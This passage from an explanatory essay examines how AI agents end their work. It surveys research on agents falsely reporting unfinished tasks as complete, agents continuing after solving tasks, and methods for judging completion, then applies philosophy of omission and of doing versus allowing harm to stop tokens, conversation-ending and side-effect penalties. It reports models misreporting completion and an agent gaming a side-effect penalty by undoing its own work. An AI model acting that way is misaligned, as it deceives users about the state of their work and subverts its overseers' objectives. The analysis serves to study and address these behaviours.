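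In another experiment, the model lost the tool for the unfinished step and was told that another system would handle it. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the step was still not done. The models may have taken "completed" to mean that they had nothing left to do themselves. When an agent has nothing left to do but the task is unfinished, the runtime can stop calling the agent, but it shouldn't tell the user that the task is finished.

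Asking the model again is not a reliable safeguard. A model that had left out its report usually answered correctly when asked separately about the stage. But when Wang and colleagues asked models that had wrongly reported completion, all 820 replies again said that the task was complete.

### How the stopping rule affects success

Wang and colleagues then ran eight models under different stopping rules. Each model attempted 12 tasks six times per rule, and a run succeeded if the environment showed that the model had carried out both steps.

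| Stopping rule | Succeeded | Ended by a missing or premature tag | Stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on a "completed" tag or a missing tag | 40.8% | 24.3% | 33.3% |
| Hand back control when a message has no tool call | 53.8% | 0% | 45.5% |
| Check the environment and tell the model to continue if work remains | 81.1% | 0% | 18.6% |

In a stalled run, the agent handed the turn back to a user who had nothing to add. Qwen3.7-Max made this mistake in the research tasks, and stalled runs made up nearly half of the runs under the second rule.

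Under the tag rule, almost all tag-related endings came from missing tags. Only 1.6% of runs ended because the model claimed completion too early. The first two rules aren't exactly comparable because only the models under the tag rule had to follow the reporting instructions, which may have affected their work.

The third rule did best, but its success depended on the message the runtime sent to the model. The message stated that the task was incomplete and instructed the model to use default values for any missing information. Without the instruction to use defaults, the success rate was 40.8%, the same as with the tag rule.

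### Runs that continue after the task is solved

*Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) measures how long coding agents continue after they have solved a task. The tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports with tests that show whether a set of code changes fixes the bug. The agents never see these tests.

A logging program sat between the agent and the model. Before passing on each request to the model, it saved the difference between the current code and the original. After the run, Cim and colleagues tested every distinct patch in a separate copy of the project, so the measurement couldn't influence the agent. If the first correct patch appears at step $F$ and the agent stops at step $S$, the share of the run that comes afterwards is

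$$\frac{S-F}{S}.$$

An agent that writes a correct patch at step 30 but stops at step 48 takes 18 of its 48 steps, or 37.5%, after solving the task.

The main experiments used two open models on two versions of the benchmark, Verified (500 Python tasks) and Multilingual (300 tasks in nine programming languages). The step counts and shares of the run are medians over the solved tasks.

| Measure | Qwen3-Coder, Verified | Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | Laguna-XS.2, Verified | Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual |
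|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 43.8% | 22.3% | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| First correct patch | step 30 | step 34 | step 38 | step 50 |
| End of run | step 48 | step 54 | step 95 | step 108 |
| Share of run after first correct patch | 35% | 37% | 60% | 54% |
| Runs that lost a correct patch for good | 1% | 8% | 5% | 8% |

The last row counts only runs that had a correct patch at some point. Two commercial models showed a similar lag on Verified, with a median share of 54% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 36% for GPT-6 Luna.

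Checks (running tests, writing new ones and building the project) made up 48–63% of the later steps across the models and benchmarks that Cim and colleagues broke down this way. Reading files and searching the code made up another 15–29%. Further changes to the source code made up only 2–6%, except for one model on a harder benchmark, where they made up 19%.

Even these few edits undid some of the solutions. In the main experiments, between 3% and 31% of the runs that reached a correct patch broke it and later repaired it. Another 1–8% broke it and ended with it broken, so stopping earlier would have kept the correct patch. The extra steps also cost money, since every step sends a growing context back to the model. By the end of the run, the context was typically 28–78% longer than at the first correct patch.

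Agents that act in simulated physical environments can have more trouble stopping. *Done, But Not Sure*, a 2026 paper by Chen, Fang and colleagues, describes a test in which an agent has to reach a goal and then report success. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but did not report success in 201 of them. After reaching the goal, it mostly moved around the environment. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to report success in only four episodes.

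### When further checking is reasonable

The official tests make a correct patch easy to recognise after the run. During the run, the agent has only the bug report, the existing code and whatever tests it runs or writes. The termination lag therefore measures how many steps a perfect stopping rule could save, but not how many of those steps were mistakes given the information the agent had.

Stopping right after the first edit would have solved fewer tasks than continuing. On Verified, about 44% of Qwen3-Coder's runs reached a correct patch at some point. The first edit was correct in 82% of those runs, or about 36% of all runs. By continuing, the model solved 43.8%. For Laguna-XS.2 on Multilingual, the first edit was correct in about 25% of runs, and the model eventually solved 48%.

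Suppose the current patch is correct with probability $p$. Let $f$ be the chance that further work fixes a wrong patch and $b$ the chance that it breaks a correct one. Continuing makes success more likely if

$$(1-p)f > pb.$$

The figures for Qwen3-Coder on Verified imply that $f$ is about 0.12 and $b$ about 0.01. If cost doesn't matter, continuing is worthwhile until the probability that the patch is correct reaches about 92%. But these figures are averages over whole runs, and running the same test a tenth time helps much less than running it the first time. Checking also helps only if the checks are good, and Cim and colleagues cite research showing that agents' own tests often accept wrong patches.

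A patch can also pass the benchmark's tests but have a problem they don't cover. Further work on the patch can't improve its score, but it might help a user.

### Ending runs that are likely to fail

Some runs should end before the task is finished because the agent is very unlikely to succeed. *AgentStop* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) presents a small program that monitors agents running on a laptop, where a long failed run drains the battery. At each step, the program records the ten lowest probabilities among the tokens the model generated, the number of tokens, and how much the text repeats the previous step. A set of decision trees uses these measurements to predict whether the run will succeed.

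On difficult coding and web-search tasks, ending runs early reduced the energy wasted on failed runs by 15–20%, while stopping fewer than 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) predicts failure from the model's hidden states after the first round of interaction. The developer chooses what share of successful runs must survive, such as 90%, and the method sets its thresholds to meet that target.

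Neither method depends on the model to end its turn. Both predict failure rather than completion, so they do little to reduce the extra steps in successful runs. Ending a run from outside can also leave a change half made.

### Requiring evidence before stopping

A second language model can also help prevent early stops by judging whether the task is complete. Advani found that such judges tend to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. On AppWorld, where agents write no closing message, the best judge scored 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

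*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) replaces the judge with a fixed program that decides whether the model can stop when it proposes to. The proposal must list each required answer, the tool results that support it, and the calculation that derives the answer from those results.

Suppose the task is to find the combined March sales of two shops. The model outputs a total of 500 and cites two tool results. The program checks that both tool calls succeeded, that the results are for the right shops and month, and that the figures add up to 500. If one figure is from April, the program continues the run and sends the model a code indicating why the check failed.

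Liu first tested the method on 288 recorded states with a deliberate fault, such as a missing answer or a hidden tool error. Its program accepted none of them as complete. A completion check modelled on existing agent software accepted 252, and a language model that read the full record accepted 56. The language model also rejected 18 of 36 states in which the task was complete, while the program accepted all 36.

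In the second test, agents continued from either a finished or an unfinished state. The main results were:

| Measure | Existing controller | Language-model judge | Evidence check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped too early from an unfinished state | 40 of 66 | 18 of 66 | 0 of 66 |
| Continued unnecessarily from a finished state | 0 of 66 | 21 of 66 | 0 of 66 |
| Completed the task with supporting evidence | 92 of 132 | 64 of 132 | 97 of 132 |

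The zero in the first row is partly built into the method, because the program checks for the same support that defines a premature stop. A program that never allowed a stop would also score zero in that row, so the more informative result is that the agents completed about as many tasks as before. Even with the evidence check, 35 of the 132 runs did not reach a supported answer within their limit of four decisions and three extra tool calls.

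The evidence check nearly doubled the average number of turns per run compared with the existing controller, from 1.09 to 1.99, although these tasks were very short. It also added an average of about 4,650 tokens, 2.3 seconds and a quarter of a cent per run.

The method relies on the task contract, a list of required answers and permitted calculations that someone has to write before the run, and on the software that turns tool results into evidence. The program can't check either one. It will accept an answer based on a false value that the software recorded, and it will let the agent stop without meeting a requirement that the contract left out. In the telecom task, a contract that required at least 200 Mbps would have kept the run going at 27.5 Mbps, but one that only required a working connection would have let it end.

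A complete contract is easy to write for Liu's tasks, which were synthetic look-ups and calculations. Writing one would be much harder for the research tasks that Fei and colleagues used, 70 of which had no measurable target. A complete contract for a bug fix would need to cover what the hidden tests check, and a user who reports a bug has usually not written those tests.

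## Whether ending a response is an action or a refraining

People say an agent decided to stop when it hands in unfinished work, and they say the same of a chatbot that ends its turn after one sentence. "Decide" can mean at least three things here: selecting an option, carrying out a plan about length, or stopping for a reason. Each meaning needs different evidence.

### What it means to decide to stop

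The weakest claim is that the model selects stopping, meaning that it gives probabilities to several next tokens and the program then picks a stop token. The recorded probabilities are enough to show this, although it also helps to add "Reply with one word" to the prompt and check that the probability of stopping rises after the first word. Every stop token a model emits is a decision in this sense, as is a spam filter's choice of folder.

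The claim that a model plans the length of its response is stronger than the claim that its activations carry information about that length. A speaker who has promised to take two minutes plans by leaving out anecdotes from the start, and so finishes on time. Probes that predict response length from a model's activations can't show on their own that the model plans in this way. To show that, researchers would have to change an internal signal and see the whole response adapt to it.

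It is harder to show that a model stops for a reason, because the reason usually appears alongside other cues. In the telecom tests, GPT-6 Astra correctly reported completion only after the customer said thanks or confirmed the fix, so it may have been responding to the repair or to the customer's words. Researchers could separate the two by scripting a customer who says thanks before the repair and nothing after it. A model that reports completion at the right moment in both this version and the original is at least tracking whether the repair is done.

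Even people can refrain from something for a reason without deliberating. In *Freedom, Responsibility, and Omitting to Act*, Clarke describes someone who sees a sign warning of fresh paint and doesn't touch the surface. Clarke thinks people make decisions to settle uncertainty about what to do, and here there was none, so the person came to intend not to touch the paint without having to decide. Similarly, a model that ends its turn right after "2 + 2 = 4." may still be responding to reasons, even if it shows no sign of having weighed them.

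### Whether chance rules out choice

The program usually draws each token at random, so one could object that stopping is a matter of chance rather than a choice. If the stopping probability is 0.7, about seven in ten runs end at that point, and nothing about the model explains why a particular run did.

It makes more sense to judge whether a stop was a choice or an accident by how much the model's probabilities explain it than by whether the token was drawn at random. Otherwise, a developer could turn accidents into choices just by switching to greedy decoding, which involves no random draw and leaves the model unchanged. If the end-of-sequence token had a probability of 0.99, almost any draw would have ended the output, so the stop reflects what the model learned. If the probability was 0.001, in the middle of a sentence, the stop is more like a slip of the pen. At 0.5, the model made stopping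 likely, but the draw determined whether it happened.

A person who tosses a coin to decide whether to go home has at least chosen to decide that way. A model hasn't chosen its sampling rule, which the developer or the user sets. This is a good reason to judge a model by its probabilities over many runs rather than by one draw.

Another reply is that every other token is equally a choice not to stop. This is correct as a description of how tokens are selected, because a stop token could have been drawn in place of each ordinary one. It also means that the objection from chance is too broad, because if sampling prevents a stop from being a choice, it prevents every word of the answer from being one too.

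The reply fails for the stronger senses of "decide". It resembles Sartre's claim, which Clarke quotes and rejects, that "not to choose is, in fact, to choose not to choose". Clarke imagines Carla, who is deliberating whether to help a friend. If a new consideration occurs to her just as she would have made up her mind, she doesn't decide then, but she hasn't decided to wait either. Similarly, a model that follows "New" with "York" selects a token other than EOS, but nothing suggests that it considered ending there and had a reason to go on.

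### One event under several descriptions

Philosophical accounts of not doing something are easier to compare using a single case. A user asks how to get mould off bathroom tiles. The model explains how to dilute bleach and scrub the tiles, then ends its turn. It could have added that mixing bleach with an acidic cleaner releases a toxic gas.

Walton (1980), in *Omissions and Other Negative Actions*, gives an example from a hospital that shows how one piece of behaviour can have several descriptions. Smith moved a finger, and by doing so flicked a switch, turned off a ventilator, and stopped Jones's heart and breathing. The ending of the bleach answer has a similar series of descriptions:

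1. The model gave the stop token a high probability, and the program drew it.
2. The response ended.
3. The turn passed to the user.
4. The user received no warning about the gas.

Only the last description is negative. Walton advises against asking whether a whole sequence is positive or negative, because a negation can enter at different points. A hospital intern who steps in to stop a nurse from giving a drug performs a positive act with a negative result. If the intern instead lets the patient have the drug by writing nothing on the chart, the act is negative and the result is positive. The bleach answer follows the first pattern, because the model emitted a token and the result was that there was no warning.

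Bennett's *Précis of Events and their Names* (1991) distinguishes events from facts. When the Norwegian politician Vidkun Quisling betrayed Norway, his betrayal and the disservice he did the country were one event, but that he betrayed Norway and that he did it a disservice are two facts. Similarly, emitting the token and ending the turn can be one event, but that the model emitted the token and that it ended the turn are two facts. The first can be true without the second, as it was for the Llama 3 users whose program ignored the end-of-turn token.

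This also helps answer whether two different stop tokens make two actions or one. The program draws only one stop token on any occasion, so the question is whether the two possible events would be of the same kind. They differ as tokens, but if the program closes the turn after either one, they are the same kind of action at the level of the turn. Yang and colleagues chose that level when they counted both as STOP. But Llama 3.1's end-of-message and end-of-turn tokens are two kinds of action even at that level, because only the end-of-turn token hands control to the user.

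### Refraining by preventing oneself

In 1971 the philosopher Myles Brand proposed a definition of refraining, which Walton sets out in two parts. A person refrains from an action if and only if he doesn't perform it and he does something else in order to prevent himself from performing it. Brand's example is a policeman who holds his arm at his side to keep from shooting a fleeing suspect. The argument for such a definition is that refraining must involve more than not acting, because at any moment there are countless things a person isn't doing, and he has refrained from very few of them.

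Walton gives two counterexamples to Brand's definition of refraining. In the first, an officer shouts "Stop or I'll fire" at a fleeing youth in order to avoid shooting, then fires and misses. The officer hasn't shot the youth and did something to prevent it, so the definition wrongly counts this as refraining. In the second, Cass has her jaws wired shut to keep herself from eating. Two weeks later she tries to eat a chocolate cake and fails, and it would be odd to say she refrained. One repair Walton considers is to require a direct connection between the preventive step and the action that doesn't happen.

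The stop token in the bleach answer has that direct connection. It comes where the warning would have begun, and it prevents the warning because the program draws no more tokens for that response. But the purpose may be missing. If the model stopped because answers to cleaning questions usually end there, it did nothing *in order to* keep itself from giving a warning, so by Brand's definition it didn't refrain.

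Logicians use a similar formula that leaves purpose out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inaction versus Refraining/Forebearing* gives it as

$$\text{RF}\,p = \text{BA}\,\neg\,\text{BA}\,p,$$

where $\text{BA}\,p$ means that the agent brings it about that $p$. A person refrains if she brings it about that she does not bring about $p$. If a model counts as an agent that brings things about, the bleach answer satisfies this formula whatever the model did or didn't intend.

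### Negative descriptions of ordinary events

A mime stands frozen for many minutes. Holding the pose takes effort and constant small adjustments, so it is an action. Clarke argues in *Negative Agency* that the mime's not moving is this same action, described in terms of something it isn't. Nelkin and Rickless attribute this view of such cases to Bruce Vermazen in their review of Clarke's book *Omissions*. Vermazen also described "displacement refraining", in which someone does one thing to prevent herself from doing another, such as putting her hands in her pockets to keep from taking a chocolate.

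Jonathan Payton extends the idea to every case. Payton (2016), in *The logical form of negative action sentences*, opposes a growing consensus that omissions are only absences of events. The argument in Payton's *Negative Actions* (2021) starts from three claims that can't all be true:

- Omitting to do something is a way of acting.
- Whenever someone acts, there is an event that is the action.
- Someone can omit to do something without there being any event that is the omission.

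Payton keeps the first two and rejects the third. An omission is then whatever event ensured that the person didn't do the thing. If Alice keeps herself from being rude by biting her tongue, her refraining is the biting. If she omits to kiss Beth because she just stands there nervously, her omission is the standing. This view explains how Charlie can see Alice omit to kiss Beth, since the omission is an event he can see.

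On Payton's view, the model's omission of a warning in the bleach case is its emission of the stop token. This would still be true if the model had recommended a brush and then stopped, because it could have added a warning after the sentence about the brush. However, the stop token ensures only that this response contains no warning, and the model can still give one if the user writes back.

In a review of the book, William Hornett objects that events are plausibly changes. Someone who refrains from eating another chocolate may just sit watching television, and it is hard to find a change that could be the refraining. The objection is much weaker against the bleach case, because emitting a stop token is a change. The output gains a token, and the program leaves the loop. Payton's view therefore fits a language model more easily than it fits the person watching television.

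Clarke (2012), in *Absence of action*, raises a different problem for identifying an omission with an action. Al forgets his plan to walk with Tom and goes jogging with Sue instead. Sue's invitation may have caused the jogging without causing Al's failure to walk with Tom, and the jogging may be fast, while the failure to walk is neither fast nor slow. Clarke also notes that forgetting to buy milk and forgetting to pick up the dry cleaning are two omissions. The model may likewise have left out both the warning and some advice to open a window when it emitted the stop token. If each omission were identical to the stop, they would be identical to each other, even though they are distinct.

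A defender of the view can answer that there is one event and two facts about it, as with Quisling. *Omissions and Their Effects* (Montminy 2020) defends a similar view, on which "Ali's non-jogging" refers to whatever Ali is doing at the time. Montminy argues that the apparent differences in causes and effects come from how people use such phrases in conversation. For the bleach answer, the dispute is mostly about what to count. Both sides can agree that the model emitted a stop token and gave no warning.

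### Omissions as absences

Clarke accepts that the mime's stillness is an action but denies that most omissions are like it. In one of his examples, a woman decides not to take a chocolate, and her arms keep hanging at her sides. The philosopher Michael Smith argues that the hanging of her arms is a bodily movement in a broad sense, because she controls their position. Clarke replies that she also controls the position of the chocolates, since she could move them, but she isn't doing anything to keep them in the box. Gravity holds both the chocolates and her arms in place, so on his view she has refrained, but no event is her refraining.

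According to Clarke, it is enough for refraining that a person

- is able to do the thing and has the opportunity,
- believes that she can do it,
- intends not to do it,
- doesn't do it because of that intention, while keeping control over whether she does, and
- is aware that she isn't doing it.

Clarke gives sufficient conditions for an unwitting omission, such as forgetting the milk: the person ought to do the thing, has the ability and opportunity to do it, believes that she can, and is unaware that she isn't doing it. A case that fails one of these conditions might still count as an unwitting omission.

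The bleach answer clearly meets some of these conditions. If the same model adds the warning in other runs of the same prompt, it has the ability, and if the length limit is far away, it has the opportunity. It is much less clear whether the model has beliefs, intentions or awareness. Clarke suggests that for an unwitting omission it may be enough not to believe that one *can't* do the thing, so the model could meet a weakened version of the conditions without having any beliefs about warnings.

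As Nelkin and Rickless explain, Clarke counts a failure to act as an omission only if some norm, standard or ideal calls for the act. A developer's safety guidelines or ordinary expectations about cleaning advice could supply such a norm. The bleach answer also contains no joke about bleach, but this isn't an omission because no norm called for a joke.

The woman can omit an action by letting her arms hang, but a model generating text has no close equivalent, because every pass through the loop yields some token. Unless something else ends the output, the model can stop only by producing a token that ends it. This is more like signing a letter without including a warning. Signing is an action, but on Clarke's view the missing warning is nothing at all.

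Nelkin and Rickless doubt that Clarke can treat some omissions as actions and others as absences. If not moving is the same as holding still, then not holding still should be the same as moving. But someone who is completely relaxed is neither trying to hold still nor moving. The generation loop has no such middle state, because at each step the model either emits another token or stops. We can therefore reasonably identify the model's *not continuing* with the stop. Its *not warning* is different, since thousands of other continuations would also have contained no warning.

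### Whether the two kinds divide neatly

Sandis (2021), in *What is it to do nothing?*, rejects the assumption behind all these accounts, that actions or their descriptions divide neatly into positive and negative ones. Gilbert Ryle held that negative acts aren't really actions, and followers of Donald Davidson hold that they are positive acts under negative descriptions. Sandis argues that every action contains inaction and every inaction contains action, because doing one thing always involves not doing others. Walton illustrates the difficulty by asking whether driving without a licence is a positive act or a negative one.

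The end of the bleach answer certainly mixes action and refraining. The model handed the turn to the user and gave no warning, and giving one would have meant not stopping. The individual descriptions are still clear enough to use, since emitting a stop token is an event and giving no warning is the absence of one. Sandis's argument is stronger against anyone who classifies the whole ending as an action or a refraining and draws a moral conclusion from that label.

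The table shows what each account implies for the missing warning, with and without an intention on the model's part.

| Account | The model had no intention about the warning | The model intended not to warn |
|---|---|---|
| Brand | Not a refraining | A refraining, if it stopped in order to prevent the warning |
| Payton | An omission, identical to the stop | A refraining, identical to the stop |
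| Clarke | At most an unwitting omission, which is an absence | A refraining, which may still be an absence |
| Sandis | Both action and inaction | Both action and inaction |

Emitting the stop token is a positive event in every row. Whether an omission counts as refraining depends on the intention, and the token itself looks the same in both columns. Clarke's conditions require the intention to be what prevents the warning. A line of reasoning such as "the user didn't ask about safety, so I'll leave that out" would be some evidence of this, although a model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to what produced its answer. Researchers would have stronger evidence if they could find an internal state that represents leaving out the warning, remove it, and see the warning appear.

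### Ending a turn and ending a conversation

The warning could also be missing because the output reached its length limit or because the model ended the whole conversation before giving it. These endings differ in what the model produces and in what the user can do next.

| Ending | What the model produces | What the program does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled stop | A stop token | Closes the response | Reply |
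| Truncation | Ordinary text | Cuts the response off | Ask for the rest |
| Ended conversation | A call to a special tool | Blocks new messages in that conversation | Start a new chat, or edit an earlier message |

In a truncation, the program ends the response, which rules out the warning, so even on Payton's view this isn't an action of the model. Clarke's conditions fail too, because the model had no opportunity to continue. The case is harder when a model emits a stop token just before the limit, where the warning wouldn't have fitted anyway. Nelkin and Rickless discuss a human parallel in which John sees a child struggling in the water and decides not to bother with a rescue. Unknown to him, sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. In Clarke's view, John isn't responsible for failing to save the child, because he couldn't have. Like John's decision, the model's stop is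 still its own, but the warning would have been missing even if the model had continued.

Ending a conversation is a more definite act than ending a turn. In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its models the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat apps, mainly as a precaution in case the models' welfare matters, according to its *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations*. The models may do this only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect an abusive or harmful conversation have failed, or when the user asks them to. They may not do it when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

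A stop token at the end of a refusal returns the turn to the user, who can repeat the request. Ending the conversation prevents that. If a model ended the conversation to avoid answering the next message, this would be a better example of Vermazen's displacement refraining than any ordinary stop. As with a stop token, the effect depends on the program as well as the model. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) notes that Microsoft's Bing Chat could also end conversations, in some cases because a separate classifier had intervened. In those cases the model hadn't ended the conversation, though the user would have seen the same result.

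Ensign and colleagues also tested whether models leave conversations when they can. A model could leave by calling a tool, writing a phrase, or answering a direct question about whether it wanted to leave. On real conversations, the models left in 0.28% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and the method. Many of the transcripts contained another model's replies, which could inflate the rate up to fourfold, and 22% of the exits under the direct question were false positives. After adjusting for both, they estimated a rate of 0.06% to 7%.

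Some of the results look like responses to reasons. The models tended to leave over abuse and harmful requests, and one Qwen model left after a user correctly pointed out its mistake. Leaving was also different from refusing. Prompts designed to get around two Qwen models' refusals made them refuse less but leave more, and the estimated rate of leaving without refusing rose from at most 2% to as much as 34%. These figures are approximate because a model that leaves often writes nothing else, so Ensign and colleagues had to measure refusals in separate responses and multiply the two rates.

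Other results weaken the case that models leave for reasons. The rate of leaving changed substantially with the method and the wording, and when models were asked directly, it could depend on whether staying or leaving was listed first. People's answers also shift with the wording of a question, so this doesn't rule out reasons altogether. But a model that leaves an abusive conversation when "leave" is listed first and stays when it is listed second is responding at least partly to the order of the options.

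## How the effects of stopping depend on what was done before

A user asks an agent to replace a database table of 100 customer records, ten of which contain a wrong address. A corrected copy is ready in a file. The agent has to delete the old table and then restore the table from the corrected copy. It could end its turn at three points:

| The agent stops | Records in the table | Wrong addresses |
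|---|---|---|
| Before the deletion | 100 | 10 |
| Between the two steps | 0 | – |
| After the restoration | 100 | 0 |

The model could emit the same end-of-turn token in all three cases. Stopping before the deletion leaves ten errors in place. Stopping halfway is worse because it leaves the user with no records.

Stopping halfway can be dangerous in a plain-text answer too. Suppose the model in the bleach example also recommends vinegar for limescale: "Then spray the tiles with vinegar, but rinse off all the bleach first, because the two together release a toxic gas." If the output ends after "vinegar", it tells the reader to make a dangerous mistake, whereas the original bleach answer only failed to warn against it. The reader would have learned less but been safer if the output had ended one sentence earlier.

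### Doing and allowing, action and inaction

A person can do harm, and not merely allow it, by failing to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives an example from the philosopher Philippa Foot, in which an actor spoils a performance by failing to turn up. So the agent may be doing harm when it stops, as well as when it deletes the table.

The reverse can also happen. In *Morality and Consequences*, Bennett imagines learning that his accountant is about to sign away a tenth of his income to pay for a well in a poor village, and phoning to forbid it. The encyclopedia uses a similar case, a cancelled direct debit, as a possible example of allowing harm by an action. Bennett classifies the phone call as positive because only a few of the ways he could have moved at that moment would have stopped the payment. He also thinks this classification has no moral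 weight, so he considers the call no worse than never sending any money.

Foot distinguishes doing harm from allowing it by looking at the sequence of events that leads to the harm. People do harm if they start the sequence, or keep it going when it would otherwise have ended. They allow harm if they remove an obstacle to a sequence that others began, or fail to stop it. Suppose a disk failure destroys the table, the user asks the agent to restore it, and the agent ends its turn without doing so. The result is an end-of-turn token and an empty database, as in the halfway stop. On Foot's account, the agent allowed this loss, because the disk failure started the sequence. In the halfway stop, the agent did the harm, because it started the sequence by deleting the table itself.

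Woollard, in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, regards Foot's account as the most promising but incomplete, since it doesn't explain what makes a sequence independent enough of a person's behaviour. Bennett's test has a different gap. It compares the ways a person could have moved her body, and a language model has no body. If we count single tokens instead, the halfway stop looks positive, because almost every token in the vocabulary would have kept the run going, but if we count whole continuations, it looks negative, because nearly all of them would also have failed to restore the table.

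### Withdrawing help

Stopping can also end help that an agent is already giving. In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, McMahan discusses people who remove what is keeping someone else alive. In two of his examples, a person jumps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has placed below. McMahan thinks the jumper's enemy would kill the jumper by pulling the net away, but the firefighter would only let the jumper die by moving it to catch two other people.

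As Woollard summarises McMahan's rule, removing protection counts as merely allowing harm if the remover provided the protection and it either isn't working yet or still depends on the remover. Removing protection that is complete and sustains itself counts as doing harm. In McMahan's original statement, the remover must also not have caused the need for help.

Suppose that after the disk failure, the agent answers database requests from a temporary copy in its own process while it prepares the restoration. If it ends its turn and the runtime shuts the process down, users lose access to the records. On McMahan's rule, the agent has allowed this loss, because it was the one providing the help and the help still depended on it. If the agent had already installed the copy in the database, where it works without the agent, deleting the copy would be doing harm.

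In the original halfway stop, the agent abandons a restoration that isn't working yet. This sounds like allowing harm, but the agent made the restoration necessary by deleting the table. Persson and Savulescu (2005), in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, explain McMahan's later view of such cases. On this view, if someone infects a patient and then disconnects the life support he was providing, the disconnection only lets the patient die, but it allows the earlier infection to become a killing. In the same way, the halfway stop would allow the deletion to become a harm.

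Persson and Savulescu reject McMahan's rule because they think it relies on hidden moral judgements. For McMahan, help can still depend on the person providing it merely because it uses that person's property, and Persson and Savulescu suspect that he calls such withdrawals "letting die" because they are permissible. On their own definition, you let something happen if

- it will happen unless you make some change,
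- you know that you can prevent it,
- you decide not to, and
- it happens because of that decision.

They compare two deaths in a blizzard. A man who walks out of a heated shelter causes his own death, but a man who stays inside and doesn't feed the fire lets himself die. If the runtime shuts down the temporary copy when the turn ends, stopping causes the loss. If the copy expires unless the agent renews it every minute, stopping only lets it expire. In the original case the table is already gone, so the agent lets it stay missing if it knows about the second step and decides not to take it. An agent that overlooked the second step wouldn't meet the definition, because it made no such decision.

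### Letting one's own earlier act do harm

In another case from this debate, a woman puts poison in a teapot in the morning, knowing that one person will drink from it in the afternoon. She can still warn him. If she doesn't, she lets her earlier act become a killing, but her silence is not a separate killing.

The halfway stop has the same structure if nobody needs the records until the next morning, because the agent can still prevent any harm by restoring them before then. The unfinished vinegar answer is even closer to the poisoning case, because the missing words are a warning. But the poisoner meant to kill from the start, whereas the agent deleted the table as a reasonable step in a job that included restoring it.

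The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two comparisons by the philosopher Jason Hanna. If the poisoner can either warn her one victim or save five strangers from drowning, it seems that she must warn the victim, although normally she should save the five. Letting her own earlier act kill someone is therefore worse than letting someone die from another cause. But if she can warn people only by driving over an unconscious person on a narrow road, it seems that she must not do it, even if five people are about to drink the tea. So letting her earlier act kill someone isn't as bad as killing.

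The second comparison applies easily to the database. An agent that has deleted a table shouldn't overwrite another customer's records to make room to restore it. It is less clear that the agent should restore the table it deleted before five others that a disk failure destroyed, since those five may matter more.

Ingmar Persson doubts that special concern for one's own acts can be justified, and says it has "an air of repulsive moral self-indulgence". An agent has more ordinary reasons to finish a restoration it started. It knows where the corrected copy is, the user asked for the restoration, and possibly nobody else knows that the table is missing. Frances Kamm points out that some arguments for the difference between doing and allowing rest on the victim's rights, which a machine can violate just as a person can. Others rest on the agent's personal point of view and may not apply to a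 machine without experiences.

The table compares these accounts on the two stops where they differ most.

| Account | Halfway stop after the agent's own deletion | Stop that shuts down the agent's temporary copy after a disk failure |
|---|---|---|
| Foot | Part of a harm that the agent began | Allowing |
| McMahan | Allowing, which turns the deletion into a harm | Allowing |
| Persson and Savulescu | Letting, if the agent knew and decided | Causing |
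| Hanna | Worse than allowing, less bad than doing | Not covered by the comparisons above |

None of them excuses stopping halfway by considering only the stop token. If the run leaves the user without a table, the agent is still the one that deleted it.

### Comparing a stop with doing nothing

Researchers who want AI agents to avoid side effects have faced a similar problem in mathematical form. To penalise an agent for changing the world unnecessarily, they have to specify what the world would have been like otherwise. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent at each step the reward

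$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state after the agent's action, and $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state for comparison. The function $d$ measures how far the two states differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Inaction baselines are defined using a no-op, an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. The initial inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had taken only no-ops since the start. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had acted as it did up to the previous step and then taken a no-op instead of its latest action.

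For the table, let $d$ be the number of records missing compared with the baseline. This is much simpler than the measures that Krakovna and colleagues used, which compare the states or rewards an agent can still reach. If stopping counts as a no-op, the results are:

| Action | Actual records | Initial baseline | Loss | Stepwise baseline | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the table | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
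| Then stop | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Or then restore | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Compared with the initial baseline, stopping halfway leaves 100 records missing, and restoring the table reduces the loss to zero. Stopping makes no difference relative to the stepwise baseline, because the table was already missing. The agent is penalized for the deletion one step earlier, but that penalty is the same whether or not it goes on to restore the records. If $d$ counted gains as well as losses, the stepwise penalty would even be 100 for restoring the table and zero for stopping.

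A loss of zero doesn't mean the outcome is good. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that researchers who study side effects use the baseline to measure an agent's impact, not to judge its performance.

Krakovna and colleagues preferred the stepwise baseline in 2018 because the initial one can reward an agent for undoing its own work. In one of their simulations, a vase on a conveyor belt will break unless the agent takes it off, and the agent earns a reward for doing so. The vase breaks in the initial baseline, so saving it counts as a deviation. With several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. With the stepwise baseline, it left the vase off the belt.

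The corrected table could give an agent the same incentive. If $d$ counted changed addresses, every correction would increase it, because the initial baseline contains the ten errors. An agent that had already received its reward could then reduce its penalty by putting the errors back.

Researchers still use the stepwise form. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it partly because it "ensures that not acting incurs zero penalty". For the same reason, the stepwise form assigns no penalty to the halfway stop.

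### Effects that come later

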